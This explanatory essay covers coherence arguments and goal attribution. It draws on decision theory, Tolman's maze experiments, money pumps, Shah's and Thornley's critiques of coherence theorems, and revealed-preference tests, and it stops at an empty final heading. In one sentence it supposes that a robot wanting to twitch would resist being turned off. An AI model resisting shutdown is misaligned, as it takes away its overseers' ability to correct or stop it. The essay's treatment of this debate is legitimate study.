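# Coherence and the attribution of goals to past behaviour

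## What does it mean to read a goal into past behaviour?

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining or predicting behaviour by what a person, an animal or a machine was trying to achieve. People routinely say that someone left early to catch the train, that a dog is scratching at the door to get out, or that a chess program gave up a knight to open a file. The explanation often comes after the fact, and the main ground for it is often that each piece of behaviour looks like a step towards the same end. Decision theorists and economists call this coherence, meaning that the choices fit together as the pursuit of one stable set of preferences. Whether coherence is good evidence of a goal is a question for psychology and philosophy as much as for economics, and difficulties arise even in very small examples.

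### A mouse at a fork

A mouse comes to the same fork ten times. Each time a piece of cheese lies at the end of one arm, left or right at random, and a lamp always shines on the side where the cheese is. On eight of the ten visits the mouse goes to that side. (The animal is a close relative of one in MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which heads for its cheese with probability 0.8. The lamp is an addition.)

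The mouse may have wanted the cheese, or it may simply turn towards light and would have done the same without any cheese. It may also have been lucky. A mouse that chose by coin toss would reach the cheese at least eight times out of ten in 56 of the 1,024 equally likely runs, or about 5.5% of the time. That is unlikely for any one mouse, but if an observer watched a hundred mice and reported only the best one, chance could easily explain the result.

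The ten visits make up the mouse's record, which is what it did in the situations it met. Its policy is what it would do in every situation it could meet, including those that never arose. The three explanations attribute different policies to the mouse.

| | Cheese left, lamp left | Cheese right, lamp right | Cheese left, lamp right | Cheese right, lamp left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks cheese | mostly left | mostly right | mostly left | mostly right |
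| Turns to light | mostly left | mostly right | mostly right | mostly left |
| Picks at random | either | either | either | either |

Only the situations in the first two columns ever occurred. More visits of the same kind would soon rule out luck, but even ten thousand would support cheese and light equally well as the goal.

Psychologists have been discussing a real record with this flaw for eighty years. In 1946 Edward Tolman and two colleagues taught rats to reach food along a path with several right-angled turns. The room's only light was a lamp behind the food. The experimenters then blocked the path and opened a fan of eighteen new ones. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that 19 of the 53 rats settled on the path that led to where the food had been, while nine chose the next most popular path. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the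 food was and worked out a short cut. Critics answered that the rats had walked towards the lamp. Tolman replied that the rats were running to the old food site and that the lamp showed them where it was. His point applies to the mouse too. A mouse that wants cheese, and has learned that the lamp marks it, will follow the lamp the first time the lamp and the cheese are in different places. It will stop only once it finds that the lamp no longer leads to cheese.

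Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, put sixty people through a virtual copy of the maze, with a packet of crisps in place of the food. Twenty of them never saw a lamp, and they tended to take paths next to the blocked one. Another twenty had the lamp in the same place throughout, and their choices shifted towards the goal. For the last twenty, the lamp moved to the opposite side before the test, but they did not follow it, and their choices centred on the old route again. The lamp therefore affected people's choices, but they were not simply heading for the light. When Duvelle and Grieves pooled 47 experiments from 13 studies, the short cut was the most popular choice, at a rate above chance, in 17% of them, and a visual cue such as the lamp governed the choice in 6%. The most common result, at 32%, was a preference for paths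 beside the familiar one. The later experiments varied the maze, the lighting and the species, so they don't settle what Tolman's own rats were doing, but they do suggest that explanations other than taking a short cut to the goal or heading for the light are worth considering.

### Outcomes, preferences and utility

Much of the literature on goals uses the vocabulary of decision theory. An outcome is how things end up, as far as the chooser cares: cheese or no cheese. A preference ranks one outcome above another. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for those preferred, say 1 for cheese and 0 for none. Acts rarely guarantee outcomes, so decision theorists multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the results. The sum is the act's expected utility:

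EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. With utilities of 1 and 0 these are also the expected utilities, so a mouse that maximises expected utility goes right. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two figures swap, and the mouse goes left once it learns of the change. Because an animal can choose well and still slip to the wrong side, the two misses at the fork do not refute the cheese explanation.

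Utilities represent more than the ranking of outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If "dry but encumbered" has a utility of 5, "wet" 0 and "dry and free" 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. A walker with the second set of utilities minds getting wet less, relative to the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, and that is a real difference between the two walkers. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding seven to each changes no choice. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a number such as 4.3 gets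 its meaning only from the preferences it represents.

An observer has to infer preferences from choices, and a choice alone is weak evidence of a preference. A walker with an umbrella may hate getting wet, or may only mildly dislike it but be sure it will rain. The theory doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't specify what people want. As the entry *utility function* on the forum LessWrong points out, nothing in the theory requires chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla.

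### Three claims in "it was pursuing cheese"

Someone who says that the mouse was pursuing cheese may be making any of three claims. The summary claim is that "it went for the cheese" is a useful short description of what the mouse did. The predictive claim is that the same description will help predict what the mouse does next. The causal claim is that getting cheese was part of what produced the behaviour.

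"It went for the cheese" is a fair summary of the ten visits by the mouse that chose by coin toss and happened to score eight. But it does not help predict the eleventh visit, and cheese played no part in any of the mouse's choices. The light-turning mouse is a harder case because the predictive claim also holds. As long as the lamp stays beside the cheese, someone who expects the mouse to go for cheese will be right about as often as someone who knows about the light. The causal claim is still false. The record looks the same in either case, so whatever supports the summary claim cannot by itself support the other two. The causal claim can also hold when the predictive one fails, as when a mouse did want cheese but is now full.

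Plenty of serious work relies only on the predictive claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, is justified by how well it predicts. Economists often treat expected utility the same way, as a tool for predicting choices that may misdescribe the psychology behind them. But the predictive claim doesn't specify the conditions under which a goal must predict behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, whereas spurious goals fit only the circumstances in which someone happened to observe it. The light-turning mouse's "goal" of cheese is spurious in this way.

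Behaviour is goal-directed when it occurs because it tends to bring about some outcome, and would change if it stopped doing so. Kenton and colleagues build their definition of an agent on this causal claim. Their example of something that is not an agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. We can correctly predict that the rock will still be stopping the water tomorrow, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adjust to keep blocking it.

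Kenton and colleagues distinguish the thermostat from the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold, and the room would get colder. The thermostat on its own therefore fails the test. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of most systems that engineers train by reward. The training would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but the finished system no longer adapts. A causal claim can therefore be true of the process that made a system but false of the system itself, and the phrase "it was trying to" doesn't specify which is meant.

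Explanations that attribute a goal differ in how much they imply about the agent's mind. *Pro-social cognition* compares two explanations, that Max is taking an umbrella in order to stay dry, and that Max is taking an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and believes that it will keep him dry. The first gives the purpose of the action without mentioning Max's mental states. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson require the second kind of explanation. In their account, which *GOALIATH* summarises, an action counts as goal-directed only if the animal shows signs of both knowing what the action leads to and wanting it.

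### Coherent without a goal, and the reverse

Past behaviour can be coherent even if no goal caused it, and a goal can cause behaviour that isn't coherent. People may still be tempted to treat coherence as proof that a goal caused the behaviour, because they can see coherence in a record but mostly can't see causes.

Behaviour can fit a preference perfectly without being directed at a goal. A stone that falls every time it is dropped behaves as if it preferred to be lower, but it doesn't fall in order to get lower. If it lands on a shelf with a deep hole just beside it, it stays on the shelf. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, an essay on where people's values come from, tsvibt asks whether a soap bubble wants a small surface or merely follows the laws of gas pressure and surface tension, and answers that both descriptions kind of hold, though the wanting needs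 more qualification. Habits can also produce perfectly consistent behaviour. A rat that has run to the same corner for water many times may keep running there after the experimenter has moved the water. Abel and Ho note that researchers look for the opposite result, a rat that stops going to the old corner, as evidence that the running was directed at a goal.

Behaviour can be entirely goal-directed without being coherent. Suppose a woman wants to finish a book and also wants to be a good friend. On Monday she turns down a dinner invitation in order to write. On Tuesday, with the same work waiting, she accepts one. On Wednesday she leaves halfway through dinner to get back to the book, but is too tired to write anything. Each action was aimed at a goal, and she would have acted differently if she hadn't expected it to serve that goal. But no single ranking of an evening of writing against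 an evening with friends fits both Monday and Tuesday, unless a second evening alone counts as a different outcome from the first. tsvibt thinks this is the normal human condition, and that a person is more like a collective of "goal-threads" than one integrated agent.

Behaviour that looks coherent can also come from conflicting goals. Abel and Ho draw a rat with a large cheese ahead and a small one off to either side. If the rat wants the large cheese and one of the small ones, it should curve towards that side on its way. If it averages the two curved routes, it may walk straight ahead, past both small cheeses. An observer would see a coherent pursuit of the large cheese and would not guess that the small ones had affected the rat's route.

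### The observer and the self-reader

In all these cases, the person reading the record has been an outsider. A goal can also look different to the agent pursuing it. *GOALIATH* adopts a scheme from the psychologists Austin and Vancouver, which distinguishes the goals that define what someone pursues, with or without awareness, from the experience of striving for them and from the goals that onlookers see. An agent that looks back over its own record to work out what it was pursuing is interpreting itself as an onlooker would. It can make the same three claims, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

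A person who reads a goal into his own past may change his later behaviour as a result, whereas an observer who writes "wants cheese" in a notebook doesn't affect the mouse. If the observer's note is wrong, it stays wrong, and a trial with the lamp on the other side may expose it. But suppose a man looks back on ten years of odd jobs, notices that most of them involved mending things, and concludes that he has been after a craft all along. In fact, he took whatever work was available near his flat. Because of his conclusion, he turns down an office job and signs up for a course in joinery. The predictive claim had no basis the day before, but his belief has made it a good one, even though the causal claim about the ten years is still false. tsvibt conjectures that people acquire many of their values in this way.

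Anyone who later reads twenty years of the man's record will see a steady progression towards woodwork, and will probably date the goal ten years too early. He is likely to make the same mistake. His later behaviour would have fitted his conclusion whether he had discovered the goal or made it up, so it is poor evidence of what he was doing before.

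## If any behaviour maximises some utility function, what does coherence rule out?

A record of past behaviour is weak evidence of a goal if any behaviour would have fitted some goal just as well. So the value of coherence as evidence depends on how much behaviour it rules out. A well-known argument seems to show that it rules out a lot, because incoherent agents end up losing things they value.

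### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that someone is glad to make one at a time, but that leaves her where she began with less money. Gustafsson (2022) uses such trades in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. In his example, a dean can offer an academic three contracts, and the academic prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

1. She holds A but prefers C, so she pays the dean $20 to swap.
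2. She holds C but prefers B, so she pays another $20.
3. She holds B but prefers A, so she pays $20 more.

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her C again. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Her strategy is also dominated, meaning that another available strategy, refusing every swap, was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

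Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, uses examples like this to make a general case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The loss need not be money. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them. In another example, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

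The usual formal version of coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
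- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The academic violates transitivity. People often violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais found. In Yudkowsky's version of the experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The first preference requires

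U(1 million) > 0.9 × U(5 million) + 0.1 × U(nothing)

Halving both sides and adding 0.5 × U(nothing) gives

0.5 × U(1 million) + 0.5 × U(nothing) > 0.45 × U(5 million) + 0.55 × U(nothing)

which is the reverse of the second preference. The second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a coin toss in front. So a trader can charge such a person a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble before the coin lands, and another penny to switch back if the toss goes their way.

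Yudkowsky concludes that if people can't see a capable machine acting in self-defeating ways, they should expect it to look roughly as if it had probabilities and a utility function. His reasoning, quoted by Richard Ngo in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), is that strong enough optimisation would remove any self-defeating pattern simple enough for people to predict. Yudkowsky also says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and that his demonstrations are informal arguments, not proofs. Others have gone further and inferred that a sufficiently capable agent must be pursuing goals.

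### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to that inference by pointing out that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let π(h) be the action its policy takes after that history. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows its policy for n steps collects n, and an agent that departs from it at any step collects less. The policy therefore maximises this function perfectly. Nothing in the construction depends on what the policy is, so it works for all of them. (If an action can end the run early, the function must also pay 0 for every step after the first departure. Otherwise an agent whose policy ends the run after three steps could do better by departing once, lasting ten steps and collecting nine.)

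The mouse at the fork went to the cheese on eight visits out of ten. Suppose it missed on the fourth and the tenth.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese is worth 1: this mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Shah's function: this mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Shah's function: a mouse that never misses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

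Under Shah's function, the two misses were the right choices, and a mouse that got the cheese every time would have made two mistakes. Each of the 1,024 possible runs has its own such function, so "the mouse maximised some utility function" is true whatever the mouse did.

If the mouse's policy really is random, we need a slightly different utility function. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so going to the cheese with probability 0.8 can be the best policy only if both arms have the same expected utility. A function that assigns every outcome the same utility meets this condition, and it fits the coin-tossing mouse equally well.

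Shah's example is a robot that just twitches, perhaps because a random number generator drives its motors. His utility function assigns 1 to each twitch the robot in fact makes. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its power supply and might resist anyone who tried to turn it off. The random robot does neither, and if it breaks down, the function gives the breakdown the highest score possible at that moment. Nobody can pump money out of this robot, because it has no preferences to exploit.

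Shah concludes only that the mathematics doesn't by itself show that an intelligent agent has goals. He still thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but he bases this on facts about the builders and their methods.

### When are two outcomes the same?

The academic is coherent if we treat each point in each history as a separate outcome, as Shah's function does. Suppose she ranks her holdings, from worst to best, as A at the start, C after one swap, B after two, and A after three. Give these the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let $20 be worth less than 1. Every swap is then worth paying for. So the money pump shows that she is incoherent only if holding A at the start and holding A after three swaps are the same outcome.

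Nobody would call a tourist incoherent for paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home, because his preference is about the whole trip. He wanted to visit Paris for a bit and then come back. Katja Grace (2021) gives this example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she imagines the airline boasting that it has money-pumped him.

Ngo adds that travellers never return to quite the same situation, because they come home older and with new memories. No axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about such differences, or about the exact timing of leaves rustling. In everyday life people ignore them, so most would call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting the same offer a second later, even though she now remembers refusing.

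The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A guest who is offered two slices of cake takes the smaller one. When his host offers the same two slices and a third, larger than either, he takes what is now the middle slice. If the options are described only as slices of cake, his choices conflict, because the first two slices were available both times and he chose differently between them. But both times he followed the same rule, taking as much cake as he could without taking the largest slice. In another of Sen's cases, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would leave if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about his host from the extra option. Sen argued that acts, unlike statements, can't contradict one another by themselves. To call choices inconsistent, an observer has to consider something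 beyond them, such as what the chooser was trying to do.

An observer can always make the guest consistent by describing his outcomes more finely, so that "a middle-sized slice" and "the largest slice on offer" are different outcomes even when the cake is the same. The philosopher John Broome argued that without a limit on such redescription, transitivity would exclude nothing. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he describes Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. His preferences form a circle unless staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they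 differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Under this rule, the guest and perhaps Maurice count as coherent, but the academic doesn't unless she has some reason to value a contract more for having given it up and bought it back. The rule also excludes the twitching robot's utility function, since there is no reason to prefer one meaningless sequence of twitches to another. But the rule is no longer a purely formal test, because applying it requires a view about which preferences are reasonable. We can't get that view from behaviour. Nobody could ever offer Maurice a choice between staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home having refused the mountains, so no choice of his can reveal which he prefers.

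Yudkowsky has to make a judgement of this kind about the gamblers. One of them might say she values the feeling of certainty, so a guaranteed $1 million is a different outcome from $1 million won by luck. Yudkowsky grants that people can value such a feeling, but doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a good chance of $5 million. He may be right, but he is then giving advice about what to value.

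Coherence by itself therefore doesn't rule out any record of behaviour. It rules out many records once someone decides which outcomes count as the same. But that decision depends on a view of what the agent wants or has reason to want, and an observer watching the mouse doesn't yet know what the mouse wants.

### Whole policies, states and simple functions

Knowing an agent's whole policy, rather than only a record of its past behaviour, would not reveal incoherence, because Shah built his utility function from the whole policy. Knowing the policy does help to distinguish the mouse that seeks cheese from the one that turns to light. But both can be equally coherent, since one scores well on a function that gives 1 for cheese and the other on a function that gives 1 for being near the lamp. An observer can tell them apart by where they go when the lamp and the cheese are on different sides,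 and that test doesn't depend on coherence.

An observer could also ask how the agent would choose between every possible pair of gambles. The axioms would then rule out many patterns of choice, including Allais's, and Shah has accepted that saying an agent maximises expected utility is not an empty claim when enough is known about what it would have done in other situations. But nearly all these choices are hypothetical. Ngo points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment over outcomes, only one of which will happen, whereas a record consists of different choices made at different times. Comparing those choices again requires assuming that the contract, or the slice of cake, is the same thing each time.

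Another repair is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how it got there. This does exclude some behaviour. Suppose a traveller goes from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back to San Francisco, over and over forever, paying $50 for each leg and spending a day in each city. If a day in each city has a fixed value, she earns the average of the three values minus $50 a day. She would do better to stay in the best city, since a day there is worth at least the average. Similarly, if the mouse's utility depends only on whether it gets cheese, its two misses were slips or errors, or else it doesn't care about cheese.

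The restriction also excludes sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. Records can be lost or forged, so the evidence of her success may not exist at any single moment. Similarly, someone who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely believing that he played the rest. States described in full detail also never recur, so the traveller is in a new state when she returns to San Francisco, and she counts as coherent again. Ngo argues that the restriction has content only if observers group states by the features that people find important. He would therefore rather give up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he had lost confidence in the two definitions he was comparing,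 though not in his general argument.

Limiting utility to resources works better in practice. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Robert must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, except when an option costs more than what remains of the budget. Otherwise, he could save more lives by reallocating the same money. He need not have any price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life, rejects every one above $600,000, and has none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

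This is still a test of coherence, and Robert could fail it. But it assumes that he wants to save lives and doesn't care how he spends the money. If he favours children over the elderly, the same spending may be wasteful by the number of lives saved but efficient by his own standard. An observer can treat the assumption as a hypothesis. If Robert's spending passes the test, that is some evidence for the hypothesis, and stronger evidence if other ways of spending the money would have failed. Economists make a similar assumption when they test purchases for consistency and treat a loaf of bread as the same good from week to week.

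In a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez proposed a third repair, which is to test whether a utility function is an efficient way to predict the behaviour. A program that predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over is short. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible twitch and selects the one that scores highest on Shah's function is much longer and predicts no better. Shah's function is also useless for prediction because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. But people can often predict a chess program with far less work by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed, or at least will seem so, when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility.

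Shah replied that "the best way to predict it" may reflect the observer's ignorance. For example, his relatives who know little about computers do best by treating their laptops as if they wanted things. A second version of Fernandez's suggestion compares the lengths of the shortest programs, so it depends less on the observer. Changing the programming language changes those lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can still determine the result when the record is as short as ten visits.

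A preference for simple functions rules out Shah's function, but it isn't enough. The simplest function gives every outcome the same number, so it fits any behaviour. "Lower is better" is nearly as simple and correctly predicts that a stone will fall. Fernandez's proposal depends on comparing the goal-based explanation with a rival that mentions no goal, and researchers can turn that comparison into a formal score. Coherence is then a feature of the goal-based model, and the evidence for a goal is that this model predicts better for its length than the rival does.

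### Are incoherent agents pushed towards coherence?

Grace thinks Shah's argument misses something because it is only about logical possibility. Coherence may leave every behaviour possible and still make some behaviours much more likely. She also distinguishes being coherent from looking coherent. An observer can always find a function that a twitching creature maximises, but the creature's own preferences may conflict. If it can notice the conflict and change itself, it may do so, even if it looked coherent from outside.

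In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening, so it ends up paying $6 for evenings only. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently in each decision, it has a reason to change. Similarly, two cars may be parked for different reasons. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

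Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a figure in between, and is unlikely to start caring about some exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, just as one driver gets further towards a destination than two people who keep taking turns driving towards different places.

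She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, lists the conditions for the pressure to work from within an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the agent must respond to the loss by becoming coherent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, because it approved of each swap separately.

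Ngo replied to Grace that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be internally coherent. Grace's argument needs preferences that are distinct from behaviour, but she suggests that a preference might be a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes across a range of circumstances. That describes behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said it would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver.

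Shah and Grace disagreed about less than it first seemed. Shah accepted that an agent which already has goals to some degree may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently, though he didn't know how strong the pressure would be. He objected to the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument support this step with facts about training. If engineers reward a system for results, training will tend to remove strategies that go round in circles, along with any preference for doing so. That is a good reason to expect goals, but it depends on the training. The training process may be what responds to outcomes, as the thermostat's designers did, whether or not the finished system does too.

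### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's starting point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People in AI safety often claim that, according to certain theorems, an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects utility functions with the four axioms but doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

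Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function represents her preferences. This is consistent with Shah's construction, because Thornley considers preferences over a fixed set of outcomes, such as the egg and the album, whereas Shah considers only behaviour and lets the outcomes include the whole history.

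A trader might try to exploit this gap in her preferences. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and so loses a dollar. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Gustafsson offers a money pump for each of the four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

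Shah replied that all theorems have assumptions, and offered a small theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and no series of switches that ends where it began loses the agent money overall, then the agent's preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences, which is much less than establishing a utility function. The premise that the agent has a price for every switch also assumes completeness. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense of the term, but found the definition odd. He thought the doubt about completeness was the same as his earlier point that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether other people had made a serious mistake.

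A preferential gap may also explain why the woman turned down dinner on Monday to work on her book but accepted an invitation on Tuesday. Perhaps she ranks neither kind of evening above the other. An observer could test whether she has a gap or is indifferent by making the dinners slightly better. If she were indifferent, she would now accept every time, but if she has a gap, she might still decline sometimes. The observer would first have to decide that all those evenings offered her the same choice.

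## When is consistent choice evidence of a goal?

Economists who study shopping decide at the start which outcomes count as the same. They define an outcome as a bundle, which is a list of how much of each good the shopper takes home. Two bundles with the same quantities are the same outcome, whatever happened before. Under this definition, a shopper's choices can contradict each other, and an observer can detect the contradiction from a list of prices and purchases. If her choices are consistent, how strongly they suggest a goal depends on how easily they could have been inconsistent.

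### Revealed preference

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have left her with change, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first, provided she always likes having more. If she had liked the other bundle at least as much, she would have done better to buy it and spend the change on something extra.

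Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on bread and milk. On her first trip bread costs $1 and milk $2, and on her second trip the prices are swapped.

| | Cost on first trip | Cost on second trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bread, 5 milk | $12 (bought) | $9 |
| 5 bread, 2 milk | $9 | $12 (bought) |

On each trip, she could have bought the other bundle and had $3 left, but she turned it down. Her first purchase implies that she prefers the bundle with more milk, and her second that she prefers the one with more bread. No utility function that rises with the quantity of each good fits both purchases.

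Some contradictions involve more than two bundles, like the academic's preferences over her three contracts. The economist Hal Varian's 1982 generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers contradictions among any number of bundles. A record satisfies GARP if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference leads from a bundle back to itself. In this section, a coherent record is one that satisfies GARP.

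Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every good will satisfy GARP, since otherwise some bundle would have to be better than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record satisfies GARP, some utility function fits it, and that function can be continuous, rise with every good and show diminishing returns. The proof in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, builds such a function. For each purchase t, it finds a number u(t) and a positive number λ(t) such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

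u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at prices t − amount spent at t)

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value, over all the purchases, of

u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of x at prices t − amount spent at t)

Suppose the shopper had instead bought 6 bread and 3 milk on the first trip, and 3 bread and 6 milk on the second. Each bundle would have cost $15 on the other trip, more than she had to spend, so she never turned down either one and the record satisfies GARP. Setting both values of u to 12 and both values of λ to 1 gives a utility equal to "bread + 2 × milk" or "2 × bread + milk", whichever is lower. Nothing else she could have afforded scores higher than what she bought. But "bread × milk" fits her purchases equally well. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some function fits, but doesn't show that the shopper had it in mind or that it is the only one.

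The test assumes that she always wants more. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function would fit every record, so nobody could fail it.

### The power of a consistency test

Suppose another shopper takes the same two trips but picks at random from the bundles that cost exactly $12, with every point on each budget line equally likely. The two lines cross at 4 bread and 4 milk. His first bundle would have been affordable on the second trip only if it has at most 4 bread, and since he buys anything from 0 to 12 bread, the chance of that is 1/3. His second bundle would have been affordable on the first trip only if it has at most 4 milk, and the chance of that is also 1/3. He contradicts himself only if both happen, so the chance that he does is 1/9.

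The power of a test is the probability that behaviour without the property tested for would fail it. Here it is 1/9 against this random shopper, who passes eight times out of nine. More trips help. If he makes n trips at each set of prices, he contradicts himself with probability

(1 − (2/3)ⁿ)²

which is about 97% when n is 10. But more trips are useless if the budget lines never cross. If prices stay the same while his income rises from $12 to $18, he could not have afforded any of his later bundles earlier, so he can't contradict himself however erratically he shops.

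The usual measure of power comes from *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987). In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) describe how the economist generates many random records for the budgets the shopper faced and counts how many fail the test. They object that the result depends on what kind of randomness the economist assumes. For example, suppose a shopper always spends between 40% and 60% of his money on each good but leaves the exact split to chance. He buys at least 4.8 units of bread on the first trip and at least 4.8 units of milk on the second, so he never contradicts himself. Neither the two-trip test nor the twenty-trip test has any power against him.

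Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford based a related measure on an idea of Reinhard Selten's. It is the proportion of real people who pass minus the proportion of random records that pass. If 95% of real shoppers passed the two-trip test, the score would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. The same pass rate on the twenty-trip test would score 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. A negative score means random records pass more often than real people do.

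### Tests on real people

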